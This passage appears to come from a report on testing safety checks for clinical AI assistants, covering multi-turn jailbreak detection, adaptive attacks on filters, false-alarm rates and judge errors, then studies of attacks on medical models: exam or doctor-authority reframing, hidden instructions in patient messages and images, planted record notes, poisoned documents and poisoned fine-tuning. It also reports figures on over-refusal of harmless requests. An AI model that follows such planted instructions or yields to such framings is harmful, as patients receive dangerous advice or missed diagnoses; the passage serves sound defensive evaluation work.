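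The guarantee holds for any scoring method, but only if new attacks come from the same source as the collected ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested strategies absent from the collection, the guaranteed rate held in most but not all cases. The guarantee does not cover false alarms, which depend on the score. One score Zhang and colleagues use is the average distance from the latest reply's embedding to its five nearest neighbours among harmless replies, which they combine with an existing jailbreak classifier.

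With false alarms set to 5 percent of harmless conversations, between 3.4 and 12.5 percent of machine-generated attacks got through. The researchers also tested attacks written by people, together with harmless conversations from real chatbot users. Of the human attacks, 19.8 percent got through, or 47.2 percent when the researchers had instructed the target model to comply readily. These attacks came from a collection of 537 conversations. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), the collection shows that skilled people exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks don't.

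### When a legitimate conversation drifts

Suppose a patient asks about metformin's side effects, then says that the nausea has lasted for weeks, that managing the illness has become exhausting, and finally that they see no point in going on. The embeddings of these messages could follow the same path as the invented one above, which would give the same drift score of 0.340, even though nothing the patient wrote breaks a rule.

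If an alarm ends the conversation, the patient loses contact just after disclosing despair and may not reach out again. A generic refusal could do similar harm. But the clinic can't switch the check off, because a request for a dose, split across several messages, could also injure someone.

Because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false. At SafeDream's false positive rate, a clinic would flag about 79 of every 1,000 legitimate conversations. The real number might be higher, because Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write their harmless conversations and replaced any that a safety classifier flagged, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

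Mishra and colleagues recommend a graded response. The system first asks the user to clarify, then adds steps such as confirmation, then switches to a more cautious model, and ends the session only if the risk persists. Even a request for clarification could feel like an accusation to the despairing patient. In a clinic, an alarm would do less damage if it brought in a member of staff while the assistant kept replying and gave crisis contacts.

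An LLM judge could also read the whole transcript. On the 240 conversations where drift barely beat chance, GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 1.000, though template-written conversations are probably easier than real ones. Mishra and colleagues consider it too slow and expensive to deploy widely. But they estimate that it costs $0.0003 per conversation, or about 30 cents per 1,000, so a clinic might worry more about sending transcripts to an outside company.

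*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the assistant itself to list signs of manipulation before each reply, rate how plausible an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation are, and then answer fully, answer with limits, or decline. The training data include 600 harmless conversations on sensitive topics, written to escalate gradually. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average success rate was 14.5 percent against the trained model and 74.9 percent against the undefended model. In tests of over-refusal, the trained model complied with 93.3 percent of requests.

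This is closer to what the patient needs, because the model has to check for an innocent explanation before it acts. But the despairing patient shows two of the signs of manipulation on its list: gradual escalation and emotional pressure, which covers expressions of distress.

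## How to test a safety check against an attacker who adapts

A clinic that has chosen a check, whether it reads embeddings, activations or whole conversations, still has to find out how well the check holds up. It can gather evidence at three levels:

1. The check works on held-out examples from the same sources as its training data.
2. It works on examples from sources that contributed nothing to its training.
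3. It works against attackers who know how it decides and who revise each attempt that fails.

A check that succeeds at the first level has learned some difference between its harmful and harmless examples. The difference may be one of style, which disappears when the texts come from somewhere else. Success at the second level rules out many such accidents, but nobody chose the new texts to get past this particular check, as an attacker would. If a check catches 99 percent of the ways to ask for a metformin dose, it will do very well on a random sample of requests, but an attacker needs only one wording from the remaining 1 percent.

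### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the drop from the first level to the second. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts. In ordinary cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the texts at a time and trains on the rest, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out one entire dataset at a time and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the AUC dropped by between 0.080 and 0.165.

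Six of the datasets contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could classify their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset from its activations with 89 percent accuracy. Embedding checks can use the same shortcut, because texts from the same dataset were also closer together in embedding space (an average similarity of 0.635, against 0.545 for texts from different datasets). Single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed the two classes.

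The averages also hide large differences between datasets and models. When the tested dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 99 percent of the attacks in one collection of prompt injections but only 43 percent of the requests in HarmBench. The probe on the smallest model caught none of those injections. Seven standard remedies changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Part of the measured drop may come from the method, since the overall AUC pools scores from separately trained probes whose scales can differ. But the failures on individual datasets are too large for a clinic to ignore, and they agree with the transfer failures other researchers found in activation probes.

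Prompts from new sources cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that reached an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out data from its training sources. They then gave it 872 harmless prompts, chosen from public collections because they touched on subjects such as security or system prompts. It flagged 31 percent of them. No threshold brought the false-alarm rate below 10 percent while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more.

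Shire and Kim tried to fix this by adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. False alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts written in the same style as the additions, but largely remained on public test prompts. A clinic that writes its own nursing exercises, trains the check on half of them and tests it on the other half could get a similarly misleading low false-alarm rate.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

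Neither of those studies tested attackers who respond to the check. The best-known study that did is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. It tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted automated attacks to each defence and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success exceeded 90 percent against most of the defences.

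Four of the 12 were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent against the fourth. At least three of the four were small classifiers built on the encoder BERT, so they closely resemble embedding checks, although none compared texts with stored anchors. Many successful texts contained nothing that looked harmful out of context, so a filter could have caught them only by also flagging many more legitimate texts. The disguised nursing exercise poses the same problem.

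The study was designed to test whether a defence can be broken, regardless of the resources required. The attackers had ample computing power, and the automated attack on the filters received the confidence score after each attempt. A clinic could hide that score, but this might not help much against people, who succeeded in every scenario even with limited feedback. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of the attackers a clinic faces.

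### Filters around a complete system

Attacks that work on a model alone may fail when a filter screens the prompt and the reply. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published attacks on seven models with six different filters. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics. At least one filter detected nearly every attack, so they concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical danger.

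That conclusion depends partly on filters that block too much. PromptGuard let almost nothing through, but it also flagged every harmless request. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a judge, caught 99 percent of plainly worded harmful requests and flagged 14 percent of the harmless ones. Llama Guard had a better balance, catching 96 percent of the harmful requests and flagging 6 percent of the harmless ones.

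The attacks were also written without these filters in mind. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues adapted one automated attack to OpenAI's moderation filter. The standard version stopped as soon as a judge rated the model's reply as a full success, and it succeeded 28.4 percent of the time with the filter in place. The adapted version kept going until the reply also passed the filter, and it succeeded 88.3 percent of the time, not far below the 97.6 percent the attack achieved with no filter.

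Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make attacks meaningfully harder. Here, the average number of rounds of automated search rose from 2.03 to 3.42. The experiment covered one filter and one small model, so other combinations may take more rounds to break, but the attacker only had to change the rule for when to stop.

### Ten attempts instead of one

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts more carefully. The layered defence marks the user's message as data, reminds the model of its safety obligations, and has the same model review its reply in a fresh context without the attacker's text. The paper compared this defence with the reminder alone and the marking alone, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker was a second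 language model that wrote its own prompts, read each reply and could try up to ten times. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Marking | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
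| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

The layered defence had the lowest rate in every column, but on Qwen its rate more than quadrupled once the attacker could try again. On Llama, the reminder and the marking looked equally good against fixed prompts, but the marking was about twice as easy to defeat when the attacker could retry. A clinic that chose between them using the published fixed-prompt figures might well have picked the worse one.

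Most of the increase on Qwen came from the number of attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, the layered defence failed on 11 with fixed prompts, on 41 when the attacker had ten attempts but received no replies, and on 48 when it also received every reply. The difference between 41 and 48 could be due to chance. But the attacker was a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the replies. The attacker was also not given any information about which defence it faced, so this test was a mild version of the third level.

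In an earlier design, Bayoumi and colleagues used a cascade to spare harmless users. A classifier scored each prompt, and the protection was applied only to those it flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73 percent of all successful attacks, so the team removed the classifier.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the name Risk@N for the share of requests where at least one of N attempts gets through, and acknowledges that its own certificate doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, this would be

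Risk@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 9.7 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 64 percent of the time, and one with a 4.0 percent chance would do so 34 percent of the time. The measured rates for the layered defence were lower, at 45.0 and 11.7 percent, probably because some requests are far easier to get through than others. Testing with repeated attempts is therefore more reliable than calculating the result from the single-attempt rate.

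### When the test attacker is weak

The designers of a defence sometimes report that it does much better under attack. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a 0 percent success rate for an automated search aimed at its guardrail. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that first measures each prompt's semantic similarity to about 2,400 known attacks, then passes prompts below a similarity threshold to further checks. The attacker replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, until the similarity fell below the threshold. Of 1,440 attack prompts, 16.1 percent got past the similarity check, 3.3 percent got past all the input checks, and 1.4 percent produced a successful jailbreak.

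These figures support using more than one kind of check, since later stages stopped most of what the similarity check missed, but they are weak evidence of robustness. In the main test on the same model, 6.9 percent of unmodified attacks got past the input checks, about twice the share of reworded attacks. A real attacker can always send the original prompt, so a properly adaptive attack should never do worse than an unmodified one. The synonyms may have weakened the attacks, and the attacker did not try to get past the later stages.

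A high success rate also needs scrutiny, because the attack may have worked without adapting. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents against deceptive pop-ups. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had ten rounds to revise a page. On average, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about 92 percent of runs. But fixed pages had already succeeded in 89 percent of runs against an undefended agent, and most of the defences made almost no difference to that rate. The embedding-based classifiers flagged none of the fixed pages, so the attacker had no detection to evade. Adaptation mattered most against defences that had worked on fixed pages. Against one detector that analyses screenshots, it raised the success rate from 15.9 to 80.6 percent.

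### Rare attacks and false alarms

A check that resists attackers may still be unusable if it raises too many false alarms, and AUC can hide this problem. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 requests, the check had a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of its alarms were real. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag only about 100 requests, and 44 percent of its alarms would be real.

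Recall would fall at a lower false positive rate, because the threshold would have to be stricter. To estimate the loss, suppose that the scores of attacks and of legitimate requests follow two bell curves of equal width. A check that catches 80 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent then has an AUC of 0.96, and it catches only 27 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

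| False positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.1%, if recall didn't change | 80% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.1%, same check as the first row | 27% | 27 | 100 | 21% |

The first and last rows describe one check with one AUC, which would also stay the same however common attacks were.

A detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUC of 0.879 on test data. At a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of attacks, 7.6 percent of its alarms were real when attacks made up 2 percent of cases, and about 0.4 percent were real when they made up 0.1 percent. The share of real alarms also depended on the kind of harmless cases, because the detector flagged those that resembled attacks more often than ordinary ones.

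Results are more useful when researchers report recall at a low, stated false positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which evaluates detectors of prompt injection, uses 1 percent. It sets each threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a real deployment has to set its threshold in advance. For the clinic, even a 1 percent rate would mean 999 false alarms per 100,000 requests.

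Another remedy is to check only high-value decisions, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends, which raises the share of attacks among the cases checked. If 10,000 of the clinic's 100,000 requests concerned doses and included all 100 attacks, checking only those would raise 495 false alarms instead of 4,995, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The rate would probably be higher, though, because legitimate questions about doses are the hardest to tell from attacks.

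### Errors by automated judges

Most attack success rates depend on an automated judge that decides whether each reply is harmful. If the judge recognises a share r of harmful replies and wrongly marks a share f of harmless ones, a true success rate of s appears as

measured rate = r × s + f × (1 − s)

Suppose a test counts 90 percent of harmful replies and 10 percent of harmless ones as harmful. If 5 percent of replies are actually harmful, the test will report 14 percent. Nearly all of the error comes from harmless replies counted as harmful, because there are so many more harmless replies.

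*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with people's on 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. On the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would hardly have helped. A majority vote wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the judges were almost unanimously wrong on some kinds of request.

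The sample makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use because another judge had already flagged every reply in it as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result applies to the disputed cases, which determine how attacks rank against each other. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, the attack that had looked strongest on one model came last. This correction can only lower a rate, since people never examined the replies that the first judge had not flagged.

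Repeated attempts make this worse, because each reply gives the judge another chance to err. If a judge wrongly marks 2 percent of harmless replies as successes and its errors are independent, it will record a false success in 18 percent of ten-attempt attacks that produce only harmless replies. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that judge error doesn't affect their comparisons, because one classifier scored everything. That is reasonable when two defences face the same number of attempts, but not when one attempt is compared with ten, so part of the increase they report could be false successes.

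A defender can estimate r and f by having clinicians label a random sample of replies, including some that the judge passed. When an attack succeeds only once in many attempts, a person should read the reply from the successful attempt. Nasr and colleagues verified all their attacks by hand.

### Small samples and confidence intervals

Ahmed and colleagues report that Reflex-Guard, their local embedding check, caught all 60 prompts with meaningless suffixes. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the catch rate, a method that works even near 0 and 100 percent, runs from 94 to 100 percent. The check could therefore still miss up to about one such attack in 17.

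When a test finds no errors in n independent cases, 3/n is a rough upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Zero false alarms in 1,000 legitimate messages is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the clinic would need about 3,000 legitimate messages without a false alarm.

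These calculations require independent cases. Ten rewordings of one request are closer to one case than to ten, since a check that misses the first will often miss the others. Bayoumi and colleagues therefore count 300 requests, however many attempts each one took. Their interval for the layered defence on Qwen is 39.5 to 50.7 percent. When they repeated the attack on 100 requests with a new random seed, the total number of successes was the same, but about a quarter of the requests had a different outcome. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular request is safe.

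*Passing the Test You Trained On* uses a bootstrap where no simple formula fits. It redraws the test set at random 1,000 times, with replacement, and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results. When it calculates rates per task, it redraws whole tasks instead of single texts to account for related cases.

None of these intervals accounts for kinds of attack missing from the sample. Reflex-Guard, for example, had 60 successes but failed on all 60 prompts framed as research or teaching.

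### Measuring over-refusal

The false positive rate depends as much on the choice of harmless texts as on the check. PromptGuard flagged 0.6 percent of the 1,000 harmless prompts that Chang and colleagues had ChatGPT write, such as a request for an email to a professor. It flagged all of the topic-matched harmless requests from Xin and colleagues. The two studies may have used different versions of PromptGuard, but a clinic that saw only the first figure would not have known that the check could flag so many harmless requests.

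The clinic needs at least three sets of permitted texts. The first is a large sample of real patient messages, which shows how often the check wrongly flags what users send. The second contains questions that resemble violations, such as what to do after an overdose, and shows where the check is too broad. The third contains honest messages in the forms that attackers use, such as real nursing exercises or messages with misspelled drug names. The most demanding version of such a test uses matched pairs of permitted and forbidden requests.

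The detector must use the same threshold for harmless texts as for attacks. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their deceptive pages, the attack's success rate against browser agents fell from 87 percent to 0, but the share of harmless pop-ups that the detector flagged rose from 1 to 77 percent. The 87 percent matches their result for fixed pages, so the attacker had apparently not adapted to the retrained detector.

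Recording which part of a defence caused each refusal also helps. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, the layered defence of Bayoumi and colleagues raised refusals from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent on Llama. The review of the reply caused only 16 of 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama, although it produced almost all of the defence's advantage over marking alone. Most of the harm to legitimate users came from the instructions added to the prompt, so a version with fewer instructions might offer similar protection with fewer wrong refusals.

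### What a robustness claim should state

If a supplier tells the clinic that its check "blocks 97 percent of jailbreaks", the clinic can't judge the claim without the following details:

- the rule that the check enforces, and whether an attack counts as successful when it passes the check or only when the model also gives a forbidden answer;
- what the attackers knew about the check, what they saw after each attempt, and how many attempts and how much computing power they had;
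- the sources of the training and test data, and which of them the developers held out entirely;
- the threshold, whether the developers fixed it before the test, and the false positive rate at that threshold on each set of permitted texts;
- the expected share of attacks in real traffic, and the number of false alarms for each real one;
- who or what judged the replies, and how often people disagreed with the judge;
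- the number of separate requests tested, with confidence intervals;
- the versions of the encoder, the anchors and the language model.

In an invented example of such a claim, attackers knew the encoder and the anchors but saw only the assistant's replies. They had 50 attempts at each of 300 requests for a personal dose, and obtained a dose that a pharmacist confirmed for 36 of the requests (12 percent, with an interval of 8.8 to 16.2). At the same threshold, fixed in advance, the check blocked 4 of 4,000 real patient messages (0.1 percent, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.26). Although less impressive than "97 percent", these figures could help the clinic decide whether a human should review every reply that mentions a quantity.

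Even after a result of 0 in 300, a better attacker might succeed. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test of this kind can't prove a defence robust and can show, at most, that a serious attempt to break it failed. The clinic would also have to repeat the test after replacing the encoder or the language model, because the earlier result would apply only to the old system.

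## How clinical AI systems have been manipulated in studies

Researchers have tested attacks on clinical models through patients' messages, notes in medical records, images, documents that the models retrieve, and training data. These routes differ in who could use them and who would be harmed.

| Way in | Who could use it | Who would be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | The patient, or someone whose software can alter what the patient sends | The patient, or the person the patient is asking for |
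| Clinical notes | Anyone who can add text to a record, such as an outside clinic, a software supplier or a member of staff | The patient whose record it is |
| Images | An outside imaging centre, or someone who can change the file before the model reads it | The patient whose disease goes unreported |
| Retrieved literature | Anyone who can publish or alter a document in the collection | Every patient whose case brings up that document |
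| Training data | A model supplier or an insider | Potentially every patient of every clinic that uses the model |

### Why medical boundaries are hard to police

Telling a pharmacist the starting dose of metformin is appropriate, but the same answer could lead a patient with failing kidneys to take a drug that is dangerous for them. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* notes that the risks of medical answers differ in kind and severity between patients and professionals. Patients often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and according to *MedRiskEval* (2025), few medical safety tests examine how a model behaves when the user is a patient. Users don't have to prove their profession in a chat window, so an attacker can easily claim to be a doctor.

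Harmful medical advice can also sound ordinary. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) point out in *MPIB* that a reply can be polite, well organised and full of disclaimers and still recommend the wrong dose or play down an emergency. Telling parents not to worry is right for most newborns, but one exposed to HIV needs preventive treatment. A check applied only to the reply can't tell these cases apart, because the difference is in the patient's record.

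### Rewording a patient's question

*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, July 2026) reports a test that closely resembles the disguised nursing exercise. MedGemma-4B is a small open model that Google trained for medical use. Its documentation rules out five behaviours, including stating exact doses and telling people that they can skip emergency care. Buskila wrote 50 questions for each behaviour, worded each question six ways, and ran every version three times, for 4,500 replies. An LLM judge counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the forbidden content, even with a disclaimer.

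The plain questions succeeded 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent when presented as exam questions and 43.7 percent when they attributed unsafe advice to the user's own doctor. Blunt orders to answer had little effect. The table gives success rates in percent for the two most effective framings.

| Forbidden behaviour | Plain question | Exam question | Doctor's supposed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
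| Stating a dose | 17.3 | 71.3 | 36.0 |
| Giving a definite diagnosis | 32.9 | 84.0 | 59.3 |
| Prescribing a treatment | 5.3 | 18.0 | 47.3 |
| Ruling on a drug combination | 87.3 | 91.3 | 50.7 |
| Saying emergency care can be skipped | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.3 |

Exam framing worked best where the forbidden answer looks like textbook knowledge. It did not weaken the rule on emergencies; only the appeal to a doctor's authority broke that rule. That appeal also made the model less likely to give a judgment on drug combinations, perhaps because asking whether it agrees prompts it to disagree.

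These percentages measure broken rules rather than harm. When the model correctly warned against taking warfarin with ibuprofen, the judge could count the reply as a violation, because the documentation leaves such decisions to clinicians. Other violations were dangerous, such as a reply to an exam question in which the model invented a daily warfarin dose for a six-month-old, with arithmetic that contradicted itself.

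The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Buskila used two other automated judges, and all three agreed on only 36.1 percent of replies. Exam framing raised the success rate under each judge, from 12.9 to 33.3 percent under one and from 6.0 to 9.9 percent under another. Buskila argues that the ranking of the framings is stable even though the percentages are not. That holds for the exam framing, but the doctor's supposed advice ranked first under one judge and last under another, so its effect is much less certain.

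Users can also ask a chatbot to write false health claims for them to spread, which harms the people who read them. Modi (2026) tested six consumer platforms and found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini showed substantial weaknesses. In an earlier test reported by GDN Online, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half the time, and four other models, including GPT-4o, gave polished false answers every time. The two tests may have used different methods, but the difference in their results suggests that developers can fix this weakness. One likely cause is training that overemphasizes helpfulness, a problem that *When helpfulness backfires* examines in medical models.

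### Altering messages on their way to the model

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks in which someone else changes a patient's honest question, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*). They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and tested them on three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario on each model three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 216 dialogues.

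Each dialogue had six turns. In the attacked runs, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions used details of the case to promote red ginseng or an opioid. Others cited invented studies or guidelines to support much more dangerous treatments, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, which causes severe birth defects. An attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn.

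The models made the recommendation the attacker wanted in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4 percent), compared with 4 of 108 normal ones. In 75 of the attacked dialogues, the recommendation persisted in the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made the recommendation in every attacked dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku resisted all three attempts involving thalidomide and three involving opioids.

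The paper's headline figure for extremely high-harm scenarios is 33 of 36 (91.7 percent). However, it lists five such scenarios, which would make 45 dialogues, and four high-harm scenarios, which would make 36. The paper appears to have swapped the results for the two categories. The corrected figure for extremely high harm is 42 of 45 (93.3 percent), which doesn't change the conclusion. The only failures were the thalidomide refusals.

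In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined attack on the leading models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Larger models were therefore not immune, but the sample is too small to conclude much more. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57 percent, and developers have since released newer models.

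The refined attack depends on malicious code in the patient's browser, for example in an extension. Code that can rewrite a message before it leaves the browser might also be able to rewrite the reply on the screen, without involving the model. A more robust model would therefore not be enough to protect this patient. Robustness matters more when the attacker controls part of the model's input but has no access to its output.

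### Persuasive notes in the record

In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner tested text planted in patient records. They used 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with a patient's case and several possible answers. They added a single passage to each case in favour of a randomly chosen wrong answer. They tried eight kinds of passage, two containing orders to the model and six meant to persuade it, for instance by citing the consensus of a specialist team. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice.

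The study also tested whether a team of models resists attacks better than a single model. Some proposed systems assign copies of a model to different clinical roles and have them discuss the case, which gives each a chance to catch the others' mistakes. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded 28.7 percent of the time against a single model, and 26.8 and 21.7 percent of the time against two such systems. With the older Llama 3.3 70B, they succeeded 52.2 percent of the time against a single model and 60.9 percent against a team.

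Discussion helps when team members make different mistakes, but here they all read the same planted passage. Most members of the Llama team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds of cases with one.

Existing defences worked well against passages that contained instructions, but the best defence against the specialist-consensus note still failed in 31 percent of cases with Qwen and 44 percent with Llama. The note contains no instruction for a detector to find, and it reads like the assessments doctors write in records every day.

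Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a model had followed the passage, then separately prompted the same model to compare that passage with the patient's findings. The model rejected the passage 84 to 89 percent of the time. They used this result to build a defence that separates symptoms and test results from opinions and removes opinions that the findings don't support. The attack success rate fell to between 3.7 and 7.4 percent, and accuracy on untouched cases changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The defence relies on the recorded findings being true, so it would presumably be worse at rejecting a forged blood result than a forged opinion.

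### Poisoned documents

Many clinical assistants search a collection of guidelines or papers and give the results to the model along with the question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The MPIB benchmark compares attacks in the user's question with attacks in retrieved documents. Most of its 9,697 items are harmless or borderline questions, while 644 are direct attacks and 582 are poisoned documents, such as a false guideline update.

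Lee, Jang and Choi ran the benchmark on 13 open models, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and several models trained for medicine. An LLM judge rated the harm in each reply from 0 to 4. Without a defence, direct attacks produced high-severity harm (3 or more) in 64.2 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the model, and poisoned documents did so in 1.6 to 64.1 percent. Medical training didn't consistently make the models safer, since a medical model had the highest rate for each kind of attack.

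The measured rate of harm depends heavily on the severity threshold. Poisoned documents led Qwen 2.5 32B to produce at least moderate harm (a score of 2 or more) in 59.4 percent of cases, but high-severity harm in 1.6 percent. Reporting only one of these figures could make the model look either badly compromised or almost safe.

The absolute rates are probably too high, because the judge's output was unusable for 27.2 percent of the attacked cases and the researchers counted all of those as harmful. The samples were also small, with 67 direct attacks and 64 poisoned documents per model, so a single case moves a result by about 1.5 percentage points. Sakib and colleagues ran all 582 poisoned documents on Qwen3.8 and Llama 3.3 and found at least moderate harm in 26.5 to 33.3 percent of cases, well below the 53.1 to 92.2 percent for the older models. They used a different judge, which may explain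 part of the gap.

MPIB also assumes that the search has already returned the poisoned document. A real attacker has to get the document into the collection and then make it rank highly for the right question. Yang, Zheng and colleagues observe in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that most earlier studies of such attacks assumed the attacker knew what users would ask.

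### Instructions hidden in images

Models that interpret images also read any words in them. For *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, tissue slides, endoscopy pictures and photographs of skin. They asked four models from 2024 to describe each image, and made 594 attempts to get them to report a healthy organ by planting an instruction in the prompt, in the image itself, or in an image shown just before it. The table shows how often the models missed the cancer.

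| Model | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Instructions that were too faint or small for a person to easily notice worked about as well as large, clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though faint text was less effective on the Claude models. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content didn't help. Telling the model to behave ethically reduced the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent but made no significant difference for the other models.

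Hospitals often receive images from outside imaging centres, sometimes on a disc, so an attacker could alter a file before it reaches the hospital's security. The patient and the radiologist might both miss the change. Even without an attack, these models missed 17 to 41 percent of visible tumours, which would rule them out as diagnostic tools. Newer models may read images much better, but the study can't show whether they also resist hidden text better.

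### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far each affect one conversation, patient or document, but someone who corrupts a model's training could affect every patient. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared corrupted training with malicious prompts. Using about 200 notes from a hospital database, they tried to make models discourage vaccination, recommend harmful drug combinations and order unnecessary tests. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation.

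| Recommendation | Original model | Malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Harmful drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.1% | 75.0% | 92.0% |

The prompt attack requires control of the instructions sent with the note, so the attacker would probably be an insider or someone who had broken into the application. Poisoning also requires a lot of access. Its effect grew with the share of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75 percent of the examples were poisoned. An outsider who slipped a few false records into a large dataset would not reach that share, but a company that supplied the finished model could.

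Standard medical exams would probably not reveal the damage. On one, GPT-4o scored 80.8 percent after clean training on drug recommendations and 80.2 percent after poisoned training. Yang and colleagues call the differences across three such exams minimal, though two of the nine comparisons show drops of 3.7 and 6.5 points, too large to be chance alone. Even so, a hospital that bought the poisoned model would have no clean version to compare it with, and a score a few points lower would look like normal variation between products.

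### False content without an attacker

A model can repeat a medical error without anyone having manipulated it, such as a doctor's mistake in a record that someone copies into a later note. A study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026) measured how often models repeat such errors. According to HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers also used 140 health myths from social media and a set of invented clinical cases, then asked each model to identify any incorrect medical information.

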